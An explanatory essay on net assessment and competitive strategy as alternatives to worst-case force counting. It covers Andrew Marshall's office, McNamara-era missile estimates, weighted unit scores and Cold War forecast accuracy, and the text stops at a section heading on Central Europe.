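# Net assessment and competitive strategies as an alternative to worst-case force counting

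## What force counting, net assessment and competitive strategies are

Net assessment is a way of judging how rival states compare militarily by studying both sides together over decades. The US Defense Department took it up in the early 1970s, during the Cold War with the Soviet Union, and set up a small office for it under Andrew Marshall, an economist by training. Its adherents offered it as an alternative to the simpler habit of counting the rival's weapons and assuming the worst about whatever is out of sight. American officials and commentators now apply both approaches to China, including its ships and its artificial intelligence programs.

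Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote in the journal Foreign Affairs that China's fleet may reach 435 ships by 2030, against 297 for the US Navy. A simple count would then put China ahead by nearly three ships to two. He also wrote that China expects to produce about a million one-way attack drones in a year, while the Pentagon plans about 300,000 over several years. RTVI's *«Получают слишком мало»* ("They get too little") relays these figures in Russian. China has these leads even though the United States spends roughly three times as much on defense.

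James Holmes, who holds a chair in maritime strategy at the US Naval War College, considers undersea warfare a lasting American advantage in the western Pacific because submarines can pass beneath the weapons China has placed along its coast to attack aircraft and surface ships. Shorouk News' *محلل استراتيجي* ("Strategic analyst"), an Arabic summary of his argument, reports that he sees no reason to change his mind. The number of Chinese ships matters little to this argument, which depends on what China's forces can do to one particular opponent, what China would have to spend to close the gap underwater, and what Chinese commanders worry about. The coastal weapons hint at those worries, since a state that buys so many of them presumably fears carriers and bombers near its shores.

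Holmes may be wrong, since China can build undersea sensors and submarines of its own, and the advantage lasts only as long as hiding a submarine stays easier than finding one. But counting ships can't settle whether he is right, because that depends on how a fight might go.

### Counting, and assuming the worst

Force counting means judging military strength by tallying troops, weapons and units. Some analysts weight the tally for quality, so that a modern tank might score 1.0 and an old one 0.6. Counting has merit because satellites can photograph a shipyard, two people who count the same ships get the same number, and a legislator can understand the result without training. The weights are more subjective because analysts choose them, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell how they were chosen.

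The larger problem is that force counts omit crews, maintenance, supply lines, geography, the plan for using the weapons, and who will be fighting whom. Marshall was already criticizing such tabulations in 1966. They usually omit cost as well. In the war with Iran, according to Semafor's *‘We’re not keeping up’*, the United States and its allies have fired million-dollar missiles at $20,000 drones. A table of interceptions would count each hit as a success, even though the defender spent fifty times as much as the attacker and could lose a long war by continuing to do so.

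Worst-case assessment often accompanies force counting, but it is a separate habit. It means assuming that each uncertain quantity about a rival is at the dangerous end of its plausible range. For example, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives estimates that China's openly released AI models trail the most advanced American ones by about three to seven months. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told the outlet that China also runs models it has not made public, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest." A worst-case assessor would assume that the hidden models must be better than the published ones, and conclude that the gap is three months at most and perhaps nothing.

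It is sensible to lean toward high estimates, because underrating a rival may lose a war, while overrating one wastes money. Asking "what if they have two hundred?" is a reasonable way to stress-test a defense plan. The problem starts when officials pass the figure up the chain of command without the "what if", and a minister receives it as the estimate.

The insurance argument also assumes that an overestimate costs only money, but an overestimate can also feed a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, and analysts in the first estimate that the second has 200. The first state builds 100 more. Analysts in the second know that their state has only 100, can think of no defensive reason for the new missiles, and advise their government to build. Within a few years the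 second state has 200. The first state's false estimate has come true because its government acted on it, and its analysts will probably believe they were right from the start. This does not apply to a rival determined to attack whatever others do. Against such a rival, a low estimate is the dangerous one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the same mechanism in AI. It argues that talk of a race with China may rest on a misreading of what China wants from the technology, and that such talk is already undermining international cooperation. These claims about motives and effects are contested.

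### Comparing both sides

The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment*, a one-paragraph job description, requires the director to assess the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of US military capabilities and potential in comparison with those of other countries, so as to identify "threats or opportunities." The job therefore goes beyond counting forces to include trends, future prospects and opportunities.

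"Net" is used as in bookkeeping, to mean what remains after setting one side off against the other. A net assessment therefore requires a rigorous examination of one's own forces. Intelligence agencies ordinarily report on foreign countries and leave out their own side, so a report on Soviet tanks might not mention the weapons meant to destroy them. A net assessment has to compare the tanks with the antitank weapons.

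The words "trends" and "prospects" in the definition lengthen the time scale. The Pentagon's studies looked 20 to 30 years ahead, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Over that span much of today's equipment will wear out or become obsolete, so things that change more slowly matter more, such as coastlines, the size of the economy, and the way a military promotes its officers and trains its crews. Net assessors look among these for an asymmetry, meaning a lasting difference between rivals in aims, geography, organization, costs or skills that affects who would prevail. The word "potential" extends the assessment to factories and budgets that have not yet produced a weapon.

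Net assessors also look for opportunities, such as a rival navy's inability to find submarines. An analyst whose only task is to list threats has no reason to record that weakness.

A net assessment is a long-term comparison of two or more rivals that covers each side's forces, doctrine (how its military intends to fight), organization, economics and perceptions. Perceptions matter because a rival decides whether to fight based on its own estimate, not Washington's. Practitioners usually divide the work into balances, each of which describes the rivals' relative standing in one defined contest, such as a region or a type of warfare. There is therefore no single US–China balance. The United States could be well ahead in undersea warfare and well behind in missiles within reach of Taiwan, and averaging the two would not help a planner.

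Net assessors still count forces, because they need to know how many ships there are before they can ask what the ships are good for. But they have no formula for weighing submarines, officer training and Chinese anxieties together, so two competent assessors can reach different conclusions from the same material. Force counting is much less prone to this problem, which is one reason it has persisted. A biased net assessor can also hide the bias more easily than someone counting ships can.

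### From diagnosis to action

A competitive strategy is a peacetime plan that sets one's own lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses. Holmes admits that the phrase sounds redundant, since all strategy is competitive, but he reads Marshall as using it to mean steering a long rivalry toward areas where one's own side is strong and the other is weak. He thinks the popular story of the Cold War, in which the United States simply outspent the Soviet Union until it collapsed, is partly true but leaves too much out. The plan included both spending more and studying the Soviet Union closely enough to know where to compete.

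Net assessment and competitive strategy are often mentioned together, and Marshall is the central figure in both, but they are different activities. A net assessment is a diagnosis, which might find that China's coastal defenses are strong against aircraft and weak against submarines, without recommending a response. A competitive strategy is a choice of how to respond, such as buying more submarines and operating them where China will feel obliged to spend heavily on hunting them.

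The diagnosis does not require that choice. Given the same finding, a government could decide that it already has enough submarines to deter a war and that the money would be better spent elsewhere. It could also open talks with some confidence, or do nothing. Competitive strategy is narrower because its planners have already decided to compete and are looking for where the rival is weakest. Anyone who hopes that net assessment will ease a rivalry needs to distinguish the two, since planners can use a finding that might have reassured their own government to worry the rival instead.

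### Marshall's office

Marshall joined the RAND Corporation, the research organization where many of the early American nuclear strategists worked, in 1949 and spent more than two decades there alongside people like Herman Kahn and Bernard Brodie. In the 1960s he also advised the Central Intelligence Agency. His biographer Schutte (2015) argues in *Casting Net Assessment* that by the time Marshall entered government, he already had most of his formative ideas about net assessment and an unusual interest in how large organizations behave. That interest matters for the method because a military is a collection of bureaucracies with habits and budgets to defend, and an analyst who treats it as a single rational decision-maker will misjudge what it is likely to build.

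In the early 1970s Marshall worked briefly for Henry Kissinger on the National Security Council staff. He moved to the Pentagon in 1973, when James Schlesinger, a former RAND colleague, was Secretary of Defense and oversaw the creation of the Office of Net Assessment. Marshall directed the office under eight presidents. The Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) dates his tenure from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015, though Schutte has him starting in October. An acting director ran the office for four months until James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, took over in May 2015. Baker stayed until March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the office. Hegseth later restored a reduced version of it.

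The Office of Net Assessment was always small. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, puts its staff at about a dozen civilians and officers and its annual budget at $10 million to $20 million, at most about one dollar in every 42,500 of the department's $850 billion budget. Think tanks and research organizations did much of its work under contract. Over the decades, the office ran thousands of war games, often jointly with the military services.

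The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2009), a formal directive, gave the Office of Net Assessment high standing by having its director report directly to the Secretary of Defense. The department's *Director of Net Assessment* (2020) updated the director's responsibilities. In practice, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the office's influence varied with each secretary's priorities and relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s.

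Most of what the office wrote is classified. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, recalled that some products "went to only one or two consumers." This makes the method hard to judge, because outsiders cannot compare the office's forecasts with events. Much of the public testimony comes from people who worked there, such as Andrew Krepinevich. In an article carried by CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he credits the office with "crucial and often contrarian analysis," which may well be right but is not a disinterested assessment.

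### Accuracy and calm

Whether the method gives more accurate judgments than worst-case counting is a separate question from whether it gives calmer ones. The standard complaint about worst-case counting is that it exaggerates, and correcting an exaggeration makes a judgment both more accurate and calmer. But when the rival really is growing stronger, a more accurate judgment can be more alarming. Krepinevich defends the office partly on the grounds that its findings anticipated, by several decades, the return of great-power competition and China's military challenge. If they did, they were accurate and gave reason for more alarm.

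The office also championed a concept for war with China called Air-Sea Battle, in which stealthy American bombers and submarines would first knock out China's long-range surveillance radars, ahead of a larger naval assault. A Chinese planner who learned of that would have reason to worry, and Chinese planners were paying attention to Marshall. Schutte quotes General Chen Zhou, the main author of several Chinese defense white papers, as saying "We translated every word he wrote."

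Net assessment may instead be a steadying influence. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that closing the office raises the risk of miscalculation and escalation because the Pentagon will understand Chinese strategy less well. It also warns that the closure will strengthen China's hand in future confrontations, so its concern is with keeping an advantage as well as avoiding mistakes. The commentary appeared less than three weeks after the closure order, so its warnings are only predictions.

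The Cold War is the best case for checking accuracy, because historians can now compare part of the Soviet record with what American analysts believed at the time. Outsiders cannot yet make this comparison for the Chinese military, let alone for unreleased AI models.

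## How worst-case force counting works and how accurate it has been

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, explained the reasoning behind worst-case planning in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). He said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case, and having the ability to cope with it." He was talking about nuclear war, where planners have no earlier wars of the same kind to learn from, but analysts have reasoned in much the same way about tanks, ships and bombers.

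### From a count to a requirement

Analysts start with what they can see. A satellite photograph might show 300 missile silos, but not how accurate the missiles are, how many would work, or how many more silos the rival plans to build. An official study of strategic forces, in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, lists silo hardness, missile accuracy and weapon reliability among the quantities for which estimates vary widely. The study also concedes that intelligence estimates had not been fully reliable in the past.

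Worst-case analysts fill these gaps with estimates from the dangerous end of the range. McNamara told his audience that planners must be "conservative" in this way about a possible attacker's capabilities and intentions. Planners also make pessimistic assumptions about their own forces. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, an official summary of McNamara's views, planners had to measure the American force "under the worst possible conditions of war initiation that can be reasonably postulated." A planner following that rule assumes that the rival's missiles work well and that few American ones survive. Both assumptions raise the number of missiles the planner asks for.

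Planners then prepare for what the rival could do, regardless of what it intends. McNamara believed the Soviet Union was not trying to acquire a first-strike capability, the ability to destroy so much of the American force that the United States could not retaliate. But he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, since the United States would keep enough weapons whatever Soviet leaders wanted. This reasoning is more careful than assuming that they were planning an attack, but it leads to ordering about as many missiles.

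Finally, planners turn the estimate into a number of weapons to buy. McNamara estimated that 400 weapons of about one megaton each, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. In an invented example, planners expect 70 percent of American weapons to survive a surprise attack, 80 percent of the survivors to work, and 90 percent of those to get past Soviet defenses. About half would arrive, so the United States would need about 800 weapons. If the planners use more cautious figures of 40, 70 and 70 percent, only a fifth would arrive and the requirement rises to about 2,000. Each cautious figure looks plausible by itself, but together they multiply the requirement by two and a half. The American alert force in 1967 carried more than 2,200 weapons.

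McNamara admitted in San Francisco that cautious planning had left the United States with more weapons than it needed. In 1961 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles but had the factories to build many, so his department prepared for many. By 1967 the American lead in warheads was larger than he had planned. He said the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Gwertzman (1967) reported in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* that McNamara appealed for arms talks partly because both countries already had surplus weapons.

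A critic in The New York Review of Books argued that McNamara had wasted billions by giving in to President Kennedy over the "missile gap," the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. If he was right, politics drove much of the American buildup, and worst-case planning gave it a respectable justification.

### Weighted counts

In 1972 the US Army asked its Concepts Analysis Agency to supply weights for adjusting force counts for quality, and the agency produced a scoring system. Barry Watts, who served twice in Marshall's office, is critical of such scores, but his *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017) sets out the calculation in full.

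The agency sorted weapons into nine categories, such as tanks, artillery and small arms. Each type of weapon got a Weapon Effectiveness Index, or WEI, which measures its quality against a reference weapon in the same category. Each category also got a weight for its importance in battle. A division's total is its Weighted Unit Value, or WUV:

WUV = sum over categories of [category weight × sum of (number of weapons × WEI)]

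Watts gives the example of an American division with 150 older tanks scored at 1.11 each and 150 newer ones scored at 1.31 each. Their scores add up to 363, and multiplying by the tank weight of 94 gives 34,122 points. The other eight categories bring the division's total to 122,696. Analysts often divided such a total by the score of a standard American armored division and reported the result in "armored division equivalents," so a formation with half the standard score counted as 0.5.

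Much of the 122,696 total is opinion. The index for an armored personnel carrier is 0.3 × firepower + 0.3 × mobility + 0.15 × survivability + 0.25 × troop capacity, and most of those terms have formulas of their own. Panels of military experts chose the category weights and estimated the characteristics that nobody could measure. The results can be odd. The division's rifles and machine guns score 10,089 points and its howitzers and rocket launchers 9,468, though few commanders would give up all their artillery to keep their rifles. An analyst can count every weapon correctly and still produce an alarming total by giving high weights to whatever the rival has most of.

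When analysts applied these scores to central Europe, they found that the advantage of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, over NATO's ground forces grew from 1.5 to 1 in 1965 to 1.85 to 1 in 1977. It is tempting to read this as a growing chance of a Soviet victory. There is even some mathematics behind the temptation. In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that each side in a gunfight loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemy shooters. If Blue has *B* soldiers of effectiveness *β* and Red has *R* soldiers of effectiveness *ρ*, then

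dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB

and the two sides are evenly matched when *ρR²* = *βB²*. Numbers are squared in this formula and quality is not, so a force outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to break even. In Lanchester's model, 1,000 soldiers who meet 500 equally good ones wipe them out and lose only 145.

Force ratios have been a poor predictor of who wins real battles. The operations researcher Robert McQuie examined 571 battles from a historical database that starts in 1600. When attackers outnumbered defenders by between 3.5 and 4 to 1, the defenders won 36 percent of the time. When defenders outnumbered attackers by between 1.33 and 4 to 1, they won only 45 percent of the time. The ratio made a large difference only at the extreme, with defenders winning just 17 percent of battles in which attackers had an advantage of 4.6 to 1 or more. In a separate study of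 80 defeats, McQuie found that half of the failed attacks ended before the attacker had lost 4 percent of its troops. Among the defeats whose main cause he could identify, enemy maneuver accounted for 64 percent and losses to enemy firepower for 12 percent.

These figures probably understate how much numbers matter, since commanders choose when to attack. A commander who attacks a larger force usually has some other reason for confidence, such as surprise or better troops. McQuie also mostly compared numbers of soldiers, so his results don't directly test weighted scores. But the ratio of 1.85 to 1 in the Warsaw Pact's favor didn't account for surprise or troop quality either, and it left out aircraft, in which both sides believed by the late 1970s that NATO was well ahead.

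Marshall wrote in 1986 that his office had found such measures useful for following long-term trends, but that they "clearly fail as predictors of outcomes of military operations." Ed Vandiver, who later directed the agency that invented the WUV, wrote to Marshall in 1992 that nobody knew what any of the scores then in use meant.

Some analysts measured military strength in money. In the RAND report *Military Expenditure, Force Potential, and Relative Military Power*, Hildebrandt (1980) built an index from what each side spent on its forces and the value of the equipment it already owned. He calculated that American force potential fell by about 10 percent between 1972 and 1977 while Soviet force potential rose. But he didn't know how long Soviet equipment lasted, so he assumed it lasted as long as American equipment. He acknowledged that his assumptions ruled out firm conclusions.

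### How caution multiplies

Worst-case estimates go furthest wrong when analysts multiply several of them together. Suppose the threat from a rival's missiles is the product of five uncertain quantities, such as the number of missiles, the warheads on each and the share that work. Express each as a multiple of the best guess, so that 1 means the guess was right. Suppose also that each has a 10 percent chance of turning out at 1.3 or more. (Formally, each is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 1 and a 90th percentile of 1.3.)

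An analyst who sets all five at 1.3 gets 1.3⁵, or 3.7 times the best guess. Each of the five values has a 10 percent chance of being reached, but if the quantities are independent, the chance that their product reaches 3.7 is only about 0.2 percent, because some quantities will turn out lower than expected and offset the others. The 90th percentile of the product is 1.3 raised to the power √5, or about 1.8. An official who wants a figure with a one-in-ten chance of being too low should plan for 1.8, about half the analyst's figure.

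Planners who are also cautious about their own side make this worse. If they add three similar quantities for American forces and set those at the unfavorable end too, the multiple rises to 1.3⁸, or about 8.2, and the chance that the situation is that bad is around one in 7,000.

Worst-case counting can produce a very unlikely estimate without anyone exaggerating. Five offices could each submit a slightly cautious number that they can honestly defend, and the person who multiplies the numbers might not realize how unlikely the result is.

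The chance of reaching 3.7 depends on whether the five quantities are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they all turn out high together, the chance is 10 percent and the worst-case analyst was right to multiply. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 5 percent. Some correlation is likely, because a government that has decided on a crash program may build more and better missiles. A planner who multiplies worst cases should therefore be able to explain what would make them all happen at once.

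### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, American analysts had to estimate how many missiles would follow. They knew little about Soviet production. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), they assumed that Soviet industry worked like American industry, which implied output of about 500 missiles a year. An American company with a working design would have started mass production, but Soviet leaders built only a few of their clumsy first model and waited for better ones. The analysts overestimated production because they expected the Soviets to act like Americans, as well as because they were afraid.

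By 1961 the US Army and Navy estimated that the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles, while the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large American missile program, estimated as many as 1,000. In September 1961, after new satellite photographs, US intelligence agencies settled on 10 to 25 launchers, which made the Air Force's highest figure at least 40 times too high.

McNamara had already concluded that the supposed gap actually favored the United States. He recalled in WGBH's interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he and his deputy needed only three or four weeks in office to reach this conclusion. He remembered the United States having about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. Bombers carried most of these, and neither country had many missiles, so the 20-to-1 ratio is weak evidence about missiles alone. Even so, the administration went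 on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles in submarines.

### The forecasts of the 1960s

By the time McNamara explained in San Francisco why the United States had overbuilt, his department was underestimating Soviet forces. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) compared 51 official forecasts of Soviet strategic forces from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The Soviet forces exceeded the middle of the forecast range 49 times and the top of the range 42 times. Wohlstetter was arguing against the popular view that the United States always overestimates Soviet forces, builds against the overestimate, and so drives the arms race.

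McNamara's papers show that forecasts of Soviet missile strength had to be raised. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he expected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers in fiscal year 1968, although a 1965 national estimate had given 514 to 582. In another memorandum, he told Johnson that an October 1966 estimate had found the Soviet Union speeding up its deployment of two types of missile. McNamara had been claiming that an American lead of 3 or 4 to 1 would last for the foreseeable future. When the speed-up became public, he would promise only a "substantial" future advantage, according to *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, a press report from the time. In 1972 the first arms control agreement between the two countries froze the Soviet Union at roughly 1,600 intercontinental missile launchers, against 1,054 for the United States.

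Wohlstetter's result seriously challenges the view that official forecasts always exaggerate, but it is somewhat weaker evidence than 49 out of 51 suggests. Many of the forecasts covered the same missile programs a year apart, so one misjudgment about how fast the Soviet Union would build could produce several misses. His comparison also starts after the missile gap, so it omits the most famous overestimate. CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, an essay on how to grade forecasts, warns that a tally of hits and misses must be selective to mean much, because some correct predictions are trivial and some mistakes matter enormously.

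The choice of what to count also matters. Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* that "arms" could mean budgets, launchers, warheads or total explosive power. The same officials who underestimated Soviet launchers overestimated Soviet missile defenses. Gwertzman reported in 1967 that the Soviet Union was building a nationwide network that might be an antimissile system, but it turned out to be a defense against aircraft.

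If the top of a range is supposed to leave a 10 percent chance of something worse, about five of Wohlstetter's 51 outcomes should have exceeded it. Most of the 51 did, so the official ranges were much too narrow. A planner who prepared for the top of the range would usually have prepared for too little while believing he was being cautious.

### The 1970s and 1980s

In the 1970s, American forecasts again overestimated Soviet forces. The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1974. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, writes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that it was soon adding about 500 intercontinental missile warheads a year, and that some intelligence projections gave it as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. At 500 a year, it would have added only about 5,000 in a decade. Many American officials feared a "window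 of vulnerability," a period in which Soviet missiles could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos. Podvig concluded that this window never existed and that the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do.

Such estimates depend heavily on how accurate the missiles are assumed to be. The chance that a warhead destroys a silo is roughly 1 − 0.5^((r/m)²), where *r* is the distance within which the explosion would destroy it and *m* is the typical miss distance. If the two distances are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and two independent shots at each of 1,000 silos would leave about 250 intact. If analysts underestimate that miss distance by 30 percent, they will put the chance at about 76 percent per shot and expect only about 59 silos to survive, roughly three-quarters fewer.

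In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces and found that its estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize those forces. Yet in 1976 a panel of outside critics called Team B accused the agency of underrating the Soviet threat.

Forecasts of China's missile force were also too high. The San Francisco speech announced a $5 billion defense against a future Chinese missile attack, and Pentagon sources told Gwertzman that China would have 10 to 50 rudimentary intercontinental missiles by the mid-1970s. China did not deploy a missile able to reach the whole continental United States until the early 1980s.

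### The case for assuming the worst

Despite these overestimates, there is a good case for worst-case planning. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb much sooner than American experts expected, as The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013) notes. Weapons also take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of a threat may respond too late. McNamara warned Johnson that the United States might not detect a Soviet multiple-warhead program until about three years before deployment. Planning only for an average surprise attack could also weaken deterrence, because a rival might be tempted to try for a very good one that would prevent retaliation.

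This argument is strongest when the precaution is cheap and reversible. In the mid-1960s McNamara's department sped up development of Poseidon, a new submarine missile, partly as a hedge against a nationwide Soviet antimissile defense. Developing a missile costs much less than deploying hundreds of them, and in principle the government can stop if the threat doesn't appear, though it may not do so. The United States began deploying Poseidon in 1971, although the Soviet Union never built the nationwide defense.

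One reason is that frightening forecasts help people who want weapons get them. The Wilson Quarterly describes how imagined future threats led directly to money for weapons, which encouraged gamesmanship over the forecasts. An agency that asks for more bombers because its existing ones were destroyed on the ground in a war game may sincerely believe the result, but it also has little reason to run a less frightening game.

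How much harm an overestimate does depends on how the rival reacts to it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records McNamara's warning about a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon," in which a heavy American missile defense would lead the Soviet Union to build enough extra missiles to cancel it out.

The strategist Colin Gray (1982) disputed the action-reaction account in *Understanding the Arms Race*, arguing that the Soviet military followed five-year plans, its own doctrine and bureaucratic inertia, and did not answer each American weapon with one of its own. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that has republished Gray's paper, also disputes the account and complains that few people check it against the history. But Gray did accept that large changes in the American defense budget would eventually affect Soviet spending.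 On his account, an unnecessary missile program might provoke no particular response, but a decade of inflated estimates that raised the whole budget could still make the rivalry more expensive for both countries.

Officials can't fix estimates that err in both directions with a standard adjustment. Halving every forecast in response to the missile gap would have made the forecasts of the 1960s worse, since they were already too low, and adding a margin to correct for the 1960s would have made forecasts worse after 1974. Each overcorrection may have helped cause the next error, because analysts remember their last embarrassment, but that is hard to prove.

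Satellite photographs settled the missile gap question in 1961 because they could show how many missiles the Soviet Union already had. The later errors were mostly about how fast it would build and how well its weapons would work, which counting existing silos could not settle, however good the photographs. To forecast those, analysts needed to know how Soviet planners chose what to build, what Soviet factories and design bureaus were good at, and what the planners expected the Americans to do.

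## How a net assessment is made, with Central Europe as the example

Satellites could not show American analysts what the Soviet Union would build next. Andrew Marshall and Joseph Loftus worked on that problem at RAND by reconstructing how the Soviet military had grown between 1945 and the early 1960s. They concluded that the usual explanations of past Soviet choices were substantially wrong. Marshall drew on that work in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), a paper for a meeting of American political scientists. He argued that most attempts to measure military power avoided the essential question of what one country's forces could do against another's.

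### What tables of forces leave out

Marshall called a table of troops and weapons "an evasion of the problem." People often claimed that American forces were stronger in 1966 than in 1960, but the claim meant little to him unless they also said how much stronger other countries had become. He even doubted that anyone could rank countries from strongest to weakest. Suppose country A's submarines could starve B, an island, while B's bombers could wreck C, and C's army could march into A. A system that gives each country one score cannot represent this situation.

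He was more impressed by a calculation that, unlike a count of soldiers, took distance into account. Analysts mapped how far into Asia the United States and China could each keep a given number of units supplied with existing transport. Contrary to what people often said, the point where the two sides were equal lay well inside the continent, even near India's northern border.

Marshall used Germany's defeat of French and British forces in 1940 to show how little equal numbers guarantee. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, notes that the Allies had more forces overall but were outnumbered in the sector where the Germans broke through. He also notes that states with larger forces have won most of their wars against states with smaller ones. So numbers matter, but a total for the whole front can hide where they matter most.

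Calculations of who would win also tended to assume that both sides would handle their forces equally well. Marshall wanted estimates that allowed for "human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning," which he considered normal in war.

Marshall suspected that military planners often avoided these difficulties by copying the rival, for example by buying bombers because the rival had, even when better air defenses might have done more good. He saw the same habit in arms control. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to watch for missiles and long-range bombers. Soviet delegates wanted inspectors in a narrow zone of Central Europe, because they held that no surprise attack could begin until ground forces had mobilized and moved forward. Each side tried to persuade the other to adopt its view. Marshall thought the West could have offered to let Soviet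 inspectors watch Western ground forces in exchange for Western inspectors watching Soviet missiles, but it never did.

The work with Loftus had also convinced Marshall that a military does not behave like a single rational planner. Under Stalin, Soviet military journals contained little new thinking about doctrine, yet the government started its atomic weapons and missile programs and greatly expanded the role of air defense. After Stalin's death, the journals filled with debate, but the forces changed very little. An analyst predicting Soviet forces from Soviet doctrine would have been wrong in both periods. Marshall also warned against reading a Soviet tank marshal's defense of tanks as a personal opinion, since defending them was part of his job. A blogger for The Diplomat made the same point about headlines on "China's naval ambitions," which might more accurately refer to the ambitions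 of the Chinese navy.

In a RAND planning game, players designed forces for each side within budget limits. Their forces were too efficient. The players scrapped old weapons faster than real militaries do, and they spent too much on new equipment and too little on upkeep and personnel. Real forces are less efficient, partly because most of each year's budget goes to programs that officials approved years before. Those earlier commitments also make forces fairly easy to forecast in the near term. Beyond four or five years, Marshall thought, a forecaster needed to understand how military organizations make decisions, and he admitted that nobody yet understood this well enough. His paper is much stronger on what was wrong with existing estimates than on what should replace them.

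### The procedure

Marshall defined net assessment more fully after he joined Henry Kissinger's staff, in a memorandum on its nature and scope that Watts dates to August 1972 and Skypek to April 1973. Net assessment was to be a careful comparison of American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries, including doctrine, training, logistics and how well equipment works in different conditions. He also wanted assessors to compare how each side designs and buys its weapons, because this affects what the weapons cost and how long they take to arrive. The aim was to show where each side was efficient or inefficient and where the United States had a comparative advantage. He did not want assessors to recommend how many divisions or ships to buy.

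In another memorandum from April 1973, he reduced the task to a few questions. Does the United States have a problem? How big is it, is it getting better or worse, and what is causing it?

President Nixon had just used the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973) to order a paper on how a national program might work. He approved the resulting plan in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, which set up a standing committee of officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had objected that the concept was ill-defined and that civilians should not assess military matters. The government overruled him, but his complaint about the definition was fair, and Marshall never fully answered it.

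Late in 1976, Marshall, who was then running the Office of Net Assessment, sent his staff a memorandum recommending a format for assessments. Watts reconstructs the format from that memorandum and other office papers. An assessment would begin with a basic judgment of where the two sides stood, given what each was trying to achieve. It would then describe long-term trends and the main asymmetries, state the key uncertainties, and end with emerging problems or opportunities.

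Skypek, following the political scientist Eliot Cohen, builds an assessment from trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, puts more weight on how large organizations distort strategy and on subjects everyone has neglected. The two accounts differ more in arrangement than in substance. Central Europe, where NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced each other across divided Germany, is a good place to see what the work involves.

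### Choosing the contest

The assessor has to decide what to assess. Marshall (1973), in *Net Assessment Memorandum*, opposed negotiating a definitive list of the first subjects because it would limit Kissinger's options. Bracken thinks choosing a neglected subject is often more valuable than having a sophisticated method. He was present in the 1970s when Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience that his institute had the world's leading experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an official asked how that was possible, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on it for a couple of days the previous week, which was more thought than the entire Defense Department had given it.

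Marshall's office made Central Europe one of its four main assessments, alongside strategic nuclear forces, naval forces and military investment. Many estimates of who would win a war there already existed, so the office could add something only by asking different questions.

The choice of which area to assess can affect the result. Lieutenant Colonel Peter Bankson wrote the office's 1978 assessment of Europe, which calculated the ratio of ground forces deployed in Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, the two Germanys, Poland and Czechoslovakia. That area is sensible for judging the first days of a war, but it leaves out Soviet divisions in the western Soviet Union, American divisions at home and all of France. In a two-month war, those might matter more than any forces already in Germany.

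The period covered makes a similar difference. In the 1950s President Eisenhower's Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small group that compared American and Soviet nuclear forces, typically looked up to two years ahead. Within two years, a government mostly has to fight with the forces it already has. Over the decades that a net assessment covers, small changes can add up. Bracken's example is the Chinese missile force facing Taiwan, which grew from almost nothing to more than 800 missiles in 20 years without changing much in any single year.

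An assessor also has to say what each side wants. NATO needed to convince Soviet leaders that an attack would fail or do them more harm than good, and West Germany wanted the alliance to do that without giving up West German territory first. Because NATO did not need to conquer Poland, a force too weak to win a war outright might still be strong enough to prevent one.

### 175 divisions

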